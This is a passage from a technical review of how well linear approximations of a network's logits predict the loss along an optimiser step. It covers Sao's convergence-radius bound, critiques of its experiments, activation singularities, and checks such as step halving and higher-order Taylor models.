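With two options, the zeros have an exact formula. Let δ = z_1(0) − z_2(0) be the logit gap at the start. Then F is zero when

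exp((a_1 − a_2)τ) = −exp(−δ)

The exponential of a complex number is negative when the number's imaginary part is an odd multiple of π, so (a_1 − a_2)τ = −δ + iπ(2n + 1) for any whole number n. The nearest zeros have imaginary part ±π on the right-hand side, which gives a convergence radius of

√(δ² + π²)/Δ_a

The real part of these zeros is the step length at which the two options would tie. It is negative if the step widens the gap. The imaginary part is ±π/Δ_a, however large the gap is.

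The table shows how the Taylor series of the loss behaves when two options start with equal logits and the correct one's lead grows to x. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−x)), and its series converges for x below π.

| Highest power kept | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.318 | 1.318 |
| 4 | 0.110 | −0.104 | −1.937 |
| 6 | 0.132 | 0.149 | 3.488 |
| 8 | 0.125 | −0.023 | −6.805 |
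| 10 | 0.127 | 0.103 | 14.051 |
| True loss | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.007 |

At a lead of 5, which is outside the radius, each added term makes the approximation worse. At a lead of 3, just inside the radius, the quadratic gives more than six times the true loss and the tenth-order polynomial gives twice the true loss. A quadratic can therefore be inaccurate even inside the radius.

### The bound for any number of classes

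With three or more classes, the zeros generally have no formula, so Sao's bound comes from a geometric argument. If τ = u + iy, each term of F is a positive number multiplied by exp(i a_k y), which we can draw as an arrow in the complex plane at an angle of a_k y. The angles of all the arrows lie within a range of Δ_a|y|.

If this range is smaller than π, all the arrows point into the same half of the plane. If we rotate the plane so that the middle of the range points to the right, every arrow has a positive horizontal part, so their sum does too and cannot be zero. Any zero must therefore have |y| ≥ π/Δ_a, so it lies at least that far from the starting point.

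Two classes with equal logits reach this bound exactly. If any class has a slope strictly between the largest and smallest, the radius is larger than the bound, because that class's term keeps the softmax denominator from reaching zero when the terms with the largest and smallest slopes cancel. The batch loss averages over examples, so its series converges at least as far as the smallest radius among them. Sao therefore uses the largest slope spread in the batch.

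### What the limit means for predictions

The normalised step r = τΔ_a/π is the ratio of the step length to the bound. The quantity τΔ_a is the largest change that the linear model predicts in the gap between any two logits, so r is below 1 exactly when every predicted change is smaller than π.

At r = 1, a step can change the odds between two options by at most a factor of exp(π), or about 23, so it can raise one of two equally likely options to a probability of at most 96%. The loss on an example can rise by at most τΔ_a, which is less than π when r is below 1.

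Sao also derived a limit from the KL divergence between the old probabilities p(0) and the new ones p(τ). The leading term is τ²/2 times the variance of the slopes under p(0). The next term depends on the slopes' third central moment, the average cube of their distance from the mean. For numbers in an interval of width Δ_a, this moment is at most Δ_a³/(6√3) in absolute value. The resulting theorem is

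|KL(p(τ)‖p(0)) − (τ²/2) Var(a)| ≤ τ³Δ_a³/(18√3)

The bound is correct, but Sao's derivation starts from log F(τ) − log F(0) − τ(log F)′(0), which is KL(p(0)‖p(τ)), the divergence in the other direction. The same argument gives a bound half as large for that direction.

From this, Sao estimates that the quadratic becomes unreliable at or before a step of about 1/(4Δ_a), roughly a twelfth of π/Δ_a. The quadratic is more accurate than this estimate suggests for two equally likely options, where the third moment is zero. In that case it overestimates KL(p(0)‖p(τ)) by 4% when the logit gap changes by 1, and by 34% when it changes by π.

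With linear logits, doubling every slope and halving the step leaves every prediction unchanged, so any limit on the step that depends only on the slope spread must be a constant divided by Δ_a. Sao takes the shared 1/Δ_a scale as confirmation that the slope spread is the right variable, but the two derivations would share that scale even if neither constant had anything to do with training failures.

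### Tests on small models

To test whether training fails near r = 1, Sao trained six small architectures to convergence and then took a single gradient step with r between 0.01 and 100. None failed below r = 1. The linear model started to fail at about r = 1, and the others between 1 and 10.

These results can be explained without Taylor series. In the linear model, a step can change a prediction only if the top option leads by less than τΔ_a. Trained classifiers usually have large leads, so a step that moves no gap by more than π will change few of their predictions. The tests support π/Δ_a as a cautious cap for these models, but they do not show that anything special happens at π.

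A further experiment used 20 random directions at three stages of training. The loss and the share of changed predictions both rose sharply near r = 1, and the gradient direction did more damage than random directions at the same r. For the random directions, Sao also calculated the step limit from a quadratic model, which is 2 divided by the curvature of the loss. This limit was always longer than π/Δ_a, by a factor of about 10 early in training and about 460 late. The factor grows because cross-entropy's curvature shrinks exponentially as predictions become confident, which is a good reason not to rely on curvature alone.

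In the temperature test, Sao divided all the logits by a temperature T between 0.25 and 64. This divides the slopes by T, so the predicted limit becomes πT/Δ_a. The step lengths at which the loss began to rise sharply had a standard deviation of 0.992 across temperatures, which fell to 0.164 after Sao divided each length by its predicted limit. The result supports scaling the limit by the slope spread, but any constant in place of π would have aligned the curves equally well.

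Sao also built a controller that enforces the limit. The optimiser proposes an update, a Jacobian-vector product along it gives the slopes, and the controller shortens the update if r would exceed 1. In the hardest test, the learning rate suddenly rose 10,000-fold during training with Adam. The table gives the median final accuracy over five runs.

| Model | Adam | Adam with gradient clipping | Adam with the controller |
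|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 31.8% | 38.7% | 95.3% |
| Perceptron with layer normalisation | 44.6% | 51.5% | 93.9% |
| Convolutional network with batch normalisation | 13.4% | 10.3% | 71.6% |

The controller clearly helps, but gradient clipping is a weak comparison. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor barely changes its updates. The controller limits the update itself. A fixed cap on the update's length would have been a fairer comparison, and would have shown how much of the benefit comes from measuring the slopes.

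In the largest test, Sao trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and no artificial spike. Here the controller set the length of every step to reach a chosen r, so it could lengthen steps as well as shorten them. The accuracies are again medians over five runs.

| Step rule | Largest r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate 0.005 | 1.11 | 80.4% |
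| Fixed learning rate 0.01 | 1.23 | 82.6% |
| Fixed learning rate 0.1 | 5.87 | 78.5% |
| Fixed learning rate 0.5 | 29.34 | 57.5% |
| Controller, r = 0.5 | 0.5 | 80.4% |
| Controller, r = 1 | 1 | 85.3% |
| Controller, r = 2 | 2 | 84.4% |
| Controller, r = 4 | 4 | 72.1% |

Accuracy was highest at r = 1, but r = 2 was less than one point behind. At r = 4 it was much lower and varied widely, with the middle half of runs between 38.9% and 74.2%. Sao writes that accuracy falls steadily as steps with r above 1 accumulate, yet the run with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 had 13 such steps and beat the 0.005 run, which had one. No fixed rate between 0.01 and 0.1 was tested, and a better one may lie in that range. A comparison with a tuned schedule that lowers the learning rate during training would be more informative.

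Sao suggests that the shrinking limit explains why learning rates usually need to decay. As training separates the logits, the slope spread tends to grow, and a step that was once safe can become too long. Sao also suggests that this caused the loss spikes that developers reported while training the language models PaLM and LLaMA, but did not test the idea on any model of that kind. No replications or replies seem to have been published yet.

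### A converging series does not mean a falling loss

The convergence radius does not indicate whether a step lowers the loss. If the logits for a single example are linear and the correct logit rises faster than all the others, its lead over every wrong option widens along the step, so the loss falls at any step length, even at r = 100.

The opposite failure requires two examples. Suppose a dataset contains the same input twice with opposite labels, and the model starts with equal logits for both labels. The average loss is then log 2, or 0.693. Changing the logit gap by 3 makes the loss 0.049 for one label and 3.049 for the other, which raises the average to 1.549, even though r is only 0.95.

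The gradient is zero at that starting point, so plain gradient descent would not take the step. But the same thing can happen along a downhill direction. If the gap starts at 1, the average loss is 0.813 and falls as the gap shrinks towards zero. A move of 3 in that direction, with the same r of 0.95, overshoots to −2 and raises the loss to 1.127.

Even a very small r can be unsafe if the learning rate is too large for the curvature. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) restates the classical result that the best solution becomes unstable when the step size η exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature at that solution. In the example with opposite labels, suppose the gap is the only parameter. The curvature at a gap of zero is 1/4, so the limit on η is 8. With η = 10, a gap of 0.1 moves to about −0.15, and the next step takes it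 even further from zero. The loss rises on the first step although r is only 0.08, so the slope-spread limit can't replace the curvature limit.

The reverse holds for logistic regression on data that a linear model can separate perfectly. Logistic regression is a two-class model with linear logits, so it meets Sao's assumption exactly. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent on such data converges with any constant step size η. The loss may oscillate at first, but it never rises again once it drops to 1/η.

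Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, show that the oscillating phase is much shorter than earlier theory guaranteed. When the step size η is above a threshold, the phase lasts at most about (ln η)^p steps, where p depends on the data's margin and rank, while the earlier bound was proportional to η. The margin measures how clearly the classes separate when every input has length at most 1. If the margin is at least 1/√2, gradient descent starting from zero lowers the loss at every step, whatever the step size. With such a margin and η = 100, the first step changes at least one example's gap by 25 or more, so r is about 8 or higher, and the loss still falls.

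Allowing the loss to oscillate can speed up training. Wu and colleagues construct a dataset on which a constant step size that never raises the loss cannot reduce it below order 1/T after T steps. A large constant step size, proportional to T, reduces the loss to about 1/T², ignoring logarithmic factors.

This comparison doesn't count against the ResNet version of Sao's controller, because that version doesn't keep the learning rate constant. On a single logistic example, it would raise the correct option's lead by π at every step. Once the loss is small, each step would divide the loss by about 23, whereas steps at a constant learning rate make less and less progress as the gradient shrinks. The controller may therefore do well because it keeps changing the predictions by a useful amount, which is unrelated to Taylor convergence.

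Wide networks are harder to reconcile with r = 1 as a general stability limit. Sao proposes that the complex zeros explain why cross-entropy training stayed stable in Haas and colleagues' wide networks as the logits grew, since the zeros' distance in logit units always includes the same π. But at the edge of that stable regime, a single step changes the logits in proportion to √m, where m is the width. These changes differ between classes because the gradient with respect to the logits sums to zero. For a given prediction error, r must then also grow as √m, so it would exceed 1 in a wide enough network without training becoming unstable. The bounded gradient of cross-entropy explains the stability more directly.

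Sao does not claim that every step above r = 1 causes divergence, and describes r as a measure of one-step risk.

### The loss does not need a series

A Jacobian-vector product gives every logit and its slope. Evaluating the linear-logit loss at any τ then takes one exponential per class, and the result is exact for linear logits, inside or outside the Taylor series' radius of convergence. The full-loss version of Abreu and colleagues' method solves the convex problem of minimising this loss directly.

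A convergence radius matters more to algorithms that extrapolate along a series than to neural network optimisers. Sao cites methods that follow the solutions of polynomial equations as the equations change, choosing each step from the distance to the nearest singularity. The optimisers normally use only one or two terms of the series, and that approximation can be badly wrong well inside the radius.

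Real-variable analysis also gives guarantees that hold at any step length. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (Bach, 2009) considers convex functions whose third derivative is at most a constant times the second. For linear logits, the second derivative of the loss is the variance of the slopes. No slope is further than Δ_a from their mean, so the third derivative is at most Δ_a times the second.

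*Posterior contraction in group sparse logit models for categorical responses* (2020) proves a multi-class inequality of this kind with a looser constant, which is four times the length of the vector of slopes measured relative to one reference class.

With V for the second derivative of the loss at the start and x = Δ_aτ, Bach's upper bound becomes

ℓ(τ) ≤ ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0)τ + V(exp(x) − x − 1)/Δ_a²

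The same formula works for a batch if Δ_a is the largest slope spread and V is the average variance. If the last two terms have a negative sum, the step must lower the linear-logit loss.

In the example with opposite labels and a starting gap of 1, this test guarantees improvement for any downhill move of up to 1.39. The loss improves for any downhill move shorter than 2. At 2, the gap is −1 and the loss is back where it started. The limit r = 1 allows a move of 3.14. Sao's choice of the slope spread is useful, since Bach's bound also depends on it. But a test for descent also needs the slope and curvature of the loss, which the convergence radius leaves out.

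### When the logits curve

All of these calculations assume linear logits. An appendix to Sao's paper includes a proposition intended to show that mild curvature reduces the radius only slightly. If C bounds the second derivatives of the logits along the step, the proposition defines

ε = Cπ²/(2Δ_a² min_k w_k)

It then states that the true radius is at least (1 − ε)π/Δ_a when ε is small, which cannot be correct as written. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every w_k by exp(c), so we can make ε as small as we like by choosing c. But this also multiplies F by exp(c), which leaves its zeros where they are.

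A two-class counterexample has logits c + τ + τ² and c. The slope spread is 1, so the predicted radius is π. With c = 10, ε is about 0.0004, and the proposition gives a radius of almost exactly π. The true zeros satisfy τ + τ² = ±iπ, ±3iπ, …, and the nearest is at a distance of about 1.45 for every c. If the first logit is c + τ + 100τ² instead, the radius is about 0.17, even though a large enough c still makes ε tiny.

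The proof mistakenly divides the error in F by the smallest weight without accounting for how the error grows with the weights. Replacing the weights with probabilities would remove the dependence on c, but the smallest probability in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can be so small that ε would be too large to be useful.

The half-plane argument gives a bound without this problem. Suppose the logits are analytic for |τ| ≤ ρ, and their second derivatives are at most C in absolute value throughout that disc, including at complex τ. Each remainder can then turn its arrow by an angle of at most Cρ²/2. The arrows' angles still fit within a range smaller than π if

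Δ_aρ + Cρ² < π

so F has no zeros within that distance. The radius is close to π/Δ_a or larger if πC/Δ_a² is much smaller than 1, and adding a constant to every logit makes no difference.

For the three-class network with its ReLU pattern held fixed, Δ_a is 1.7 and C is 2. The slopes alone suggest a radius of at least 1.85, but this bound guarantees only 0.90.

Sao argues that a factor-of-two error in the radius would rarely matter, because dangerous steps tend to have r well above 1. That may be true of the tested models, where the linear estimate worked reasonably well. But the examples show that it can't be inferred from the slopes, which contain no information about C.

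### Kinks and other singularities

Activation functions can limit the Taylor series too. If a unit's input is h and changes at rate ḣ along the step, the series of its output converges for step sizes up to the distance from h to the activation's nearest singularity, divided by |ḣ|.

| Activation | Nearest singularities |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0, on the real axis |
| tanh | ±iπ/2 |
| Sigmoid, softplus and SiLU | ±iπ |
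| Exact GELU | None |

Some software approximates GELU with a tanh, which adds singularities that the exact function doesn't have.

Normalisation layers have singularities where the squared size of their input is zero. If the input to RMS normalisation moves at right angles to itself by ρ times its own length, as in the earlier example, its squared size is proportional to 1 + ρ², which is zero at ρ = ±i. The Taylor series therefore converges only while the change is smaller than the original vector.

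ReLU networks are the most difficult case. In the three-class network, a unit switches off at τ = 0.2, where r is only 0.11. The Taylor series of the loss can still converge beyond that point, but to the loss of a network in which the unit never switched off. Any useful step in a large ReLU network crosses kinks where units switch, so r < 1 does not guarantee that the series matches the true loss. Sao acknowledges that the good results with ReLU networks were observed in the models tested and that no general theorem supports them.

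Sao compared the output limit with similar limits for attention and the feed-forward units in a tiny two-layer transformer. The attention limit is π divided by the spread of the attention scores' rates. The feed-forward limit is the 1st percentile of the kink distances. The table shows how often each limit was the smallest over five runs on images of handwritten digits.

| Stage of training | Feed-forward | Output | Attention |
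|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 94 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Middle | 48 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Late | 8 of 105 | 97 of 105 | 0 of 105 |

The median output limit fell from 0.031 early in training to 0.008 late in training, and the output limit became the tightest of the three. The median attention limit was about 20 times the output limit at every stage. A controller that used the smallest of the three limits reached a lower loss than one that used only the output limit. The kink percentile is a rough choice, since 1% of the units have kinks closer than this value.

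Sao ranks activations by the distance to their singularities, with exact GELU best and ReLU worst. Sao also proposes activations and normalisation layers without singularities, but these are untested. The ranking doesn't match the size of the linearisation error, which was slightly larger for GELU than for ReLU in the earlier calculation.

### Large vocabularies

Apart from ResNet-18, the models in Sao's tests had at most 128 dimensions, and none had more than 10 classes. Sao expects the slope spread to be larger for language models, which choose among 50,000 tokens or more, but leaves open whether they routinely train with r far above 1.

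If they do, one reason may be that the bound becomes very conservative. *Complex Random Energy Model* (Kabluchko and Klimovsky, 2012) studies the zeros of a sum of N exponentials whose exponents are independent normal random numbers multiplied by a common factor. Its results apply to F if all the tokens start with equal logits and the slopes are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. For large N, the nearest zeros then lie at a distance of about √(ln N)/s.

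With 50,000 tokens, that distance is about 3.3/s. The largest and smallest slopes would typically be about 8.5s apart, so the bound π/Δ_a would be about 0.37/s, roughly a ninth of the true radius.

Real language models do not start with equal logits, and a few tokens often have most of the probability. If two tokens split nearly all of it equally and also have the largest and smallest slopes, the bound is almost exact. But a token with a probability of one in a billion can also set the slope spread, making the cap very short while having almost no effect on the loss. At r = 1, its odds relative to any other token can rise by a factor of at most 23, so its probability is still negligible.

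## Testing a step and correcting the linear prediction

A forward pass at the new parameters shows how far the logits depart from the linear prediction. This can't be worked out from the slopes at the start of the step, or from Sao's normalised step r, which depends only on those slopes. The forward pass gives the exact logits and takes about a third of the compute of a Jacobian-vector product (JVP), so it is enough when only the logits after one particular update matter. The linear prediction is more useful when the same slopes are used for many step lengths, or when an optimiser uses them to choose a step. In those cases, a few forward passes on a sample of inputs can check the prediction.

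### Compare the changes input by input

For each input, the actual change in the logits is z(τ) − z(0) and the predicted change is τa, where a is the vector of slopes. Subtracting each change's mean over the classes removes any shift common to all the logits. The relative error is the length of the difference between the two centred changes divided by the length of the centred predicted change. For the three-class network, it is 8.9% at τ = 0.1 and 97% at τ = 0.5. Every run needs the same dropout mask and batch normalisation mode.

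The largest error matters as well as the average, because an average error of 1% over 100 inputs could mean that 99 predictions are perfect and one is off by 100%. The largest error tends to grow with the number of inputs tested, so the report should include that number.

Averaging over the vocabulary can hide errors too. *Mode Dynamics* reconstructed the logit changes of Pythia-70M over its whole pretraining run by adding up slopes taken along the way. In one version, R² was 0.9998 for centred logits pooled over 128 test contexts, but the reconstruction ranked the wrong token first in 29 of them. At that R², the typical error is 1.4% of the typical change, which over a whole training run can exceed the gap between the top two logits. For a language model, it is therefore worth reporting how often the predicted top token is right.

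### Halve the step

If the logits are smooth and τ is small, the remainder is roughly proportional to τ², so halving the step should divide it by four. The earlier Jacobian bound, which *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) also derives, has the same scaling. The test needs one more forward pass and no new slopes. These are the results for the three-class network, using the length of the centred remainder:

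| Step τ | Remainder | Relative error | Remainder divided by the remainder at τ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 8.9% | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 18% | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.396 | 82% | 9.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.190 | 123% | 3.0 |

The ratio of 9.2 is a sign of the kink at τ = 0.2, which the full step crosses and the half step does not. When both steps go well past a kink, the ratio can fall below 4, because the error from one switched unit grows in proportion to the distance past its kink.

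A ratio of 4 does not rule out kinks in a large ReLU network. When many units switch at different distances along the step, their average error is also quadratic, as the earlier calculation for switching units showed. The ratio is then close to that of a smooth network, even though the second derivatives at the start of the step leave out the curvature caused by the switching.

Higher-order terms move the ratio away from 4 less sharply, and it returns to 4 as the step shrinks. In the earlier attention example, where one token's score lead grows from 2, the ratio for its attention weight is 3.3 at τ = 2 and 3.6 at τ = 1. A ratio near 8 means the cubic term dominates, usually because the second derivative is close to zero. Chang and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-4B can be read in a similar way, using step sizes a factor of ten apart. The shortfall in their regression slope grew from 11%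 to 79% as the step size rose from 0.01 to 0.1, less than the tenfold growth that a purely quadratic remainder would give.

If the ratio settles at 2 for small steps, the slopes are probably wrong. A parameter missing from the JVP causes this, because it leaves an error proportional to τ. A kink exactly at the starting point can also cause it.

A ratio that is near 1 or varies erratically suggests rounding error. Rounding starts to hide the curvature at about the step length that gives the most accurate finite-difference slope. In the earlier example, that length was about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.13 in bfloat16. A model trained in bfloat16 may therefore need a 32-bit copy for this test.

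### Second derivatives and the 10% rule

The second derivative of each logit along v predicts the remainder before anyone takes the step. A JVP returns the slopes as a function of the parameters, so a JVP of that function returns the rates at which the slopes change. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) describes this nesting for general functions. With the JAX code for the three-class network, it takes three more lines:

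```python
def slopes(p):
    return jax.jvp(logits, (p,), (d,))[1]

a, c = jax.jvp(slopes, (p,), (d,))
# a is (1, 0, 1.7) and c is (0, 1, -2), up to rounding
```

Nesting repeats some work. For a linear layer, it needs eight matrix multiplications, but only five are different: Wy, Wẏ, Ẇy, Wÿ and Ẇẏ. Taylor mode avoids the repetition by carrying the value, the rate and the second derivative through the network together, in a bundle that *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2025) calls a jet. According to *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020), which came with a JAX implementation, the computation nesting requires grows exponentially with the order K of the derivative, while Taylor mode's grows at most as K².

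The quadratic term of logit k is z_k″τ²/2 and its linear term is a_kτ. The first is a tenth of the second, in absolute value, when

τ = 0.2 |a_k| / |z_k″|

For the third logit, the slope is 1.7 and the second derivative is −2, so the limit on τ is 0.2 × 1.7/2 = 0.17. The kink at τ = 0.2 is just beyond this limit and can't be detected from any derivative at τ = 0.

The kink can also come before the end of the step that the rule allows. Suppose the second first-layer weight is 0.02 instead of 0.2. The third logit's slope is then 1.52 and its second derivative is still −2, so the rule allows a step of 0.152. But the unit switches off at τ = 0.02. At τ = 0.152 the logit has risen by only 0.096, compared with a linear prediction of 0.231, so the error is 58% of the predicted change instead of 10%. Anyone using the rule on a ReLU network should therefore also check the kink distances, which the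 first JVP already provides.

The rule gives a limit of zero for the second logit, which has no slope. It also treats each logit separately, although only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Replacing |a_k| and |z_k″| with the lengths of the two centred vectors fixes both problems. For the three-class network, this gives a limit of 0.2 × 1.21/2.16 = 0.11, consistent with the measured error of 8.9% at τ = 0.1.

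The remainder from the comparison test also gives an estimate of the second derivative's magnitude, 2|remainder|/τ², without nested differentiation. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) computes this estimate at several fractions of a displacement, although it displaces a language model's hidden state and not its parameters. For the second logit of the three-class network, the estimate is 1 at τ = 0.1 but 3.4 at τ = 0.5, whereas the two would be equal if the logit were quadratic in τ.

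### Remedies and their costs

Several methods can shorten, check or correct the step if the linear prediction fails. In the table, a JVP counts as three forward passes.

| Remedy | Extra forward passes | Error it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter step | 1, to repeat the comparison | Errors on inputs outside the sample |
| N short steps with fresh slopes | 3N | Curvature and kinks inside each short step |
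| Line search on the true loss | 1 per length tried | Wrong logits that happen to lower the loss |
| Ratio test for damping | 1 per test | Logit errors that cancel errors in the quadratic loss |
| Second-order Taylor model | 5, or 8 with nested JVPs | Kinks and third-order terms |

Shortening the step is the simplest remedy, but the relative error falls only in proportion to τ. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% requires a step one-tenth as long, so covering the same distance takes ten times as many steps.

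Recomputing the slopes along the way can improve the prediction without shortening the total step. Over τ = 0.5, the linear prediction for the third logit of the three-class network is a rise of 0.85, but the true rise is 0.45. Four steps of 0.125, each with new slopes, give a predicted rise of 0.52. This is closer because the last two sets of slopes are computed beyond the kink.

Taking the slopes halfway along the step also improves the prediction. For a smooth logit, this cancels the quadratic error with a single JVP and leaves an error of about z_k‴τ³/24. At τ = 0.1, the midpoint slopes predict every logit of the three-class network exactly. At τ = 0.5, they predict a rise of 0.25 for the third logit, because the midpoint lies past the kink and its slope does not account for the steeper part before it.

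*Mode Dynamics* used a more accurate version of this idea on Pythia-70M. It joined 51 saved checkpoints with straight lines and computed JVPs at two, four or eight points on each line. The lines don't have to match the optimiser's path, because the total change in the logits along a line depends only on the line's endpoints.

| Slopes taken | JVPs per context | R² | Right top token |
|---|---|---|---|
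| At initialisation only | 1 | −0.018 | not given |
| 2 points per line | 100 | 0.99981 | 77.3% |
| 4 points per line | 200 | 0.99997 | 95.3% |
| 8 points per line | 400 | 0.999997 | 97.7% |

Predicting no change would score zero on this measure, so the slopes at initialisation did slightly worse than that for the whole run. Most of the lines span 3,000 or 4,000 optimiser steps, so these results give little evidence about how straight the logits are within one step.

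Recomputing the linearisation as the parameters move also helps keep them on the intended path. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) moved networks along directions in which the loss was locally flat, and recomputed those directions every 5, 20 or 50 steps, or never. More frequent updates always gave a lower loss. The difference was modest with small steps, but with large steps the loss could grow very large if the directions were never updated.

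### Checks that use the loss

A line search needs only forward passes, and Abreu and colleagues found it essential for stable Gauss-Newton training. It can also expose a bad direction. *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) solved a linearised least-squares problem for a trained network and then stepped in the direction of the solution. The linearised loss fell steadily, but the true loss improved only slightly, and only for very short steps.

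But the loss can fall even when the logits don't follow the linear prediction. When class 1 is the correct class, moving the three-class network to τ = 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.383 to 0.364, so a line search could accept the step. The linearised logits predict that the loss will rise to 0.424, and two of them are wrong by at least 0.4.

The ratio test goes further by comparing the change in the loss with a forecast. Let M be the quadratic model of the loss ℓ, and δ the proposed change in the parameters:

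ρ = [ℓ(θ + δ) − ℓ(θ)] / [M(δ) − M(0)]

A ρ near 1 means the forecast was good. Levenberg-Marquardt methods, which come from least-squares fitting, use ρ to adjust the damping λ. *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) applied this rule to neural networks, in a method that finds each step from products with the curvature matrix without storing the matrix. The method multiplies λ by 3/2 if ρ is below 1/4 and divides it by 3/2 if ρ is above 3/4. The new λ affects later steps and does not undo the current one.

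*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) reduces the computation by running the test only every fifth iteration, which adds a fifth of a forward pass per iteration on average. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) uses the same interval. But the loss on a small batch is noisy, and *Training Neural Networks with Stochastic Hessian-Free Optimization* (2013) reports that Martens's factors made λ oscillate. It uses 99/100 and 100/99 instead, which keep λ much steadier but take about 230 adjustments to raise it tenfold, compared with six under Martens's rule.

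The ratio is a poor measure of error in the linearised logits because it also reflects error in the quadratic approximation to the loss. With class 1 correct, the undamped Gauss-Newton step for the three-class network is 0.15 along −d, and ρ is about 2.1. The rule would therefore reduce the damping, even though the Gauss-Newton curvature has the wrong sign. This is harmless here because the loss fell by more than predicted. With class 3 correct, the step of 3.15 along +d gives ρ = −3.8, and the rule correctly increases the damping.

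The logit slopes can also determine a step's length before the step is tested. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* computes the direction from a layerwise approximation to the Fisher matrix that takes little compute, then picks the length that minimises the quadratic model of the loss with the exact Fisher matrix. For cross-entropy, the curvature along the step is the average variance of the logit slopes plus a damping term, so computing it takes one JVP. On an autoencoder for handwritten digits, the unscaled updates did not lower the loss unless the damping was very strong. Rescaling allowed much larger and more effective updates, but it treats the logits as linear, so it can't be used to detect their curvature.

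### Taylor models of higher order

Adding z_k″τ²/2 to each linearised logit gives a second-order model. The second derivatives z_k″ only need to be calculated once to cover every step length along v. For the three-class network, this model is exact up to the kink. At τ = 0.5, past the kink, it gives (2.5, 0.325, 1.4), while the true logits are (2.5, 0.625, 1.25). The cubic and higher terms are all zero, so adding them would not reduce the error. In any ReLU network, a Taylor model of any order keeps the starting pattern of active units.

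The quadratic correction fails differently for smooth functions, because a quadratic eventually turns the wrong way. In the attention example at τ = 2, the true weight is 0.982, and the quadratic prediction of 0.93 is closer to it than the linear prediction of 1.09. At τ = 4, the true weight is 0.998, and the quadratic prediction of 0.66 is worse than the linear prediction of 1.30.

In *Taylorized Training*, Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020) tested such models over entire training runs. They replaced image classifiers with Taylor expansions of up to fourth order around the random initial parameters, and trained these on CIFAR-10 with the same settings as the full networks. The table gives test accuracy for the narrower and wider version of each architecture.

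| Architecture | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Quartic | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow CNN | 41.3% | 61.6% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Wide CNN | 49.0% | 70.1% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 85.9% |
| Narrow residual network | 50.2% | 65.8% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 88.1% |
| Wide residual network | 55.3% | 71.7% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 91.7% |

The quadratic term alone closes 41% to 57% of the gap between the linear model and the full network. The fourth-order term adds at most 3 points, and a gap of 10 to 13 points remains. On the narrow CNN, the centred logit changes of the cubic and quartic models had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those of the full network throughout training.

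The models in these comparisons are trained separately, so the comparisons don't give the remainder at the same parameters. They are also a severe test because they cover a far greater distance than one update. Bai and colleagues prove that the gap for a model of order k shrinks as m^(−k/2) with width m, but only for smooth two-layer networks, squared loss, very small steps and a fixed training time. An earlier theoretical paper, *Beyond Linearization* (2019), shows that quadratic models of wide two-layer networks can generalise better than linear ones under some assumptions about the data.

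Later work has used second-order terms mainly to explain training. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) adds curvature to a formula that traces a model's predictions back to its training examples. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) included an approximate second-order term when tracking the loss on individual tokens and found that it had little effect. This is weak evidence that logits change linearly with the parameters, because the term describes the loss. The approximation also makes the term tiny when one of its assumptions fails, and according to the paper, that failure is expected. None of these works tests whether a second-order model predicts a language model's logits better than a linear one over a real optimiser step.
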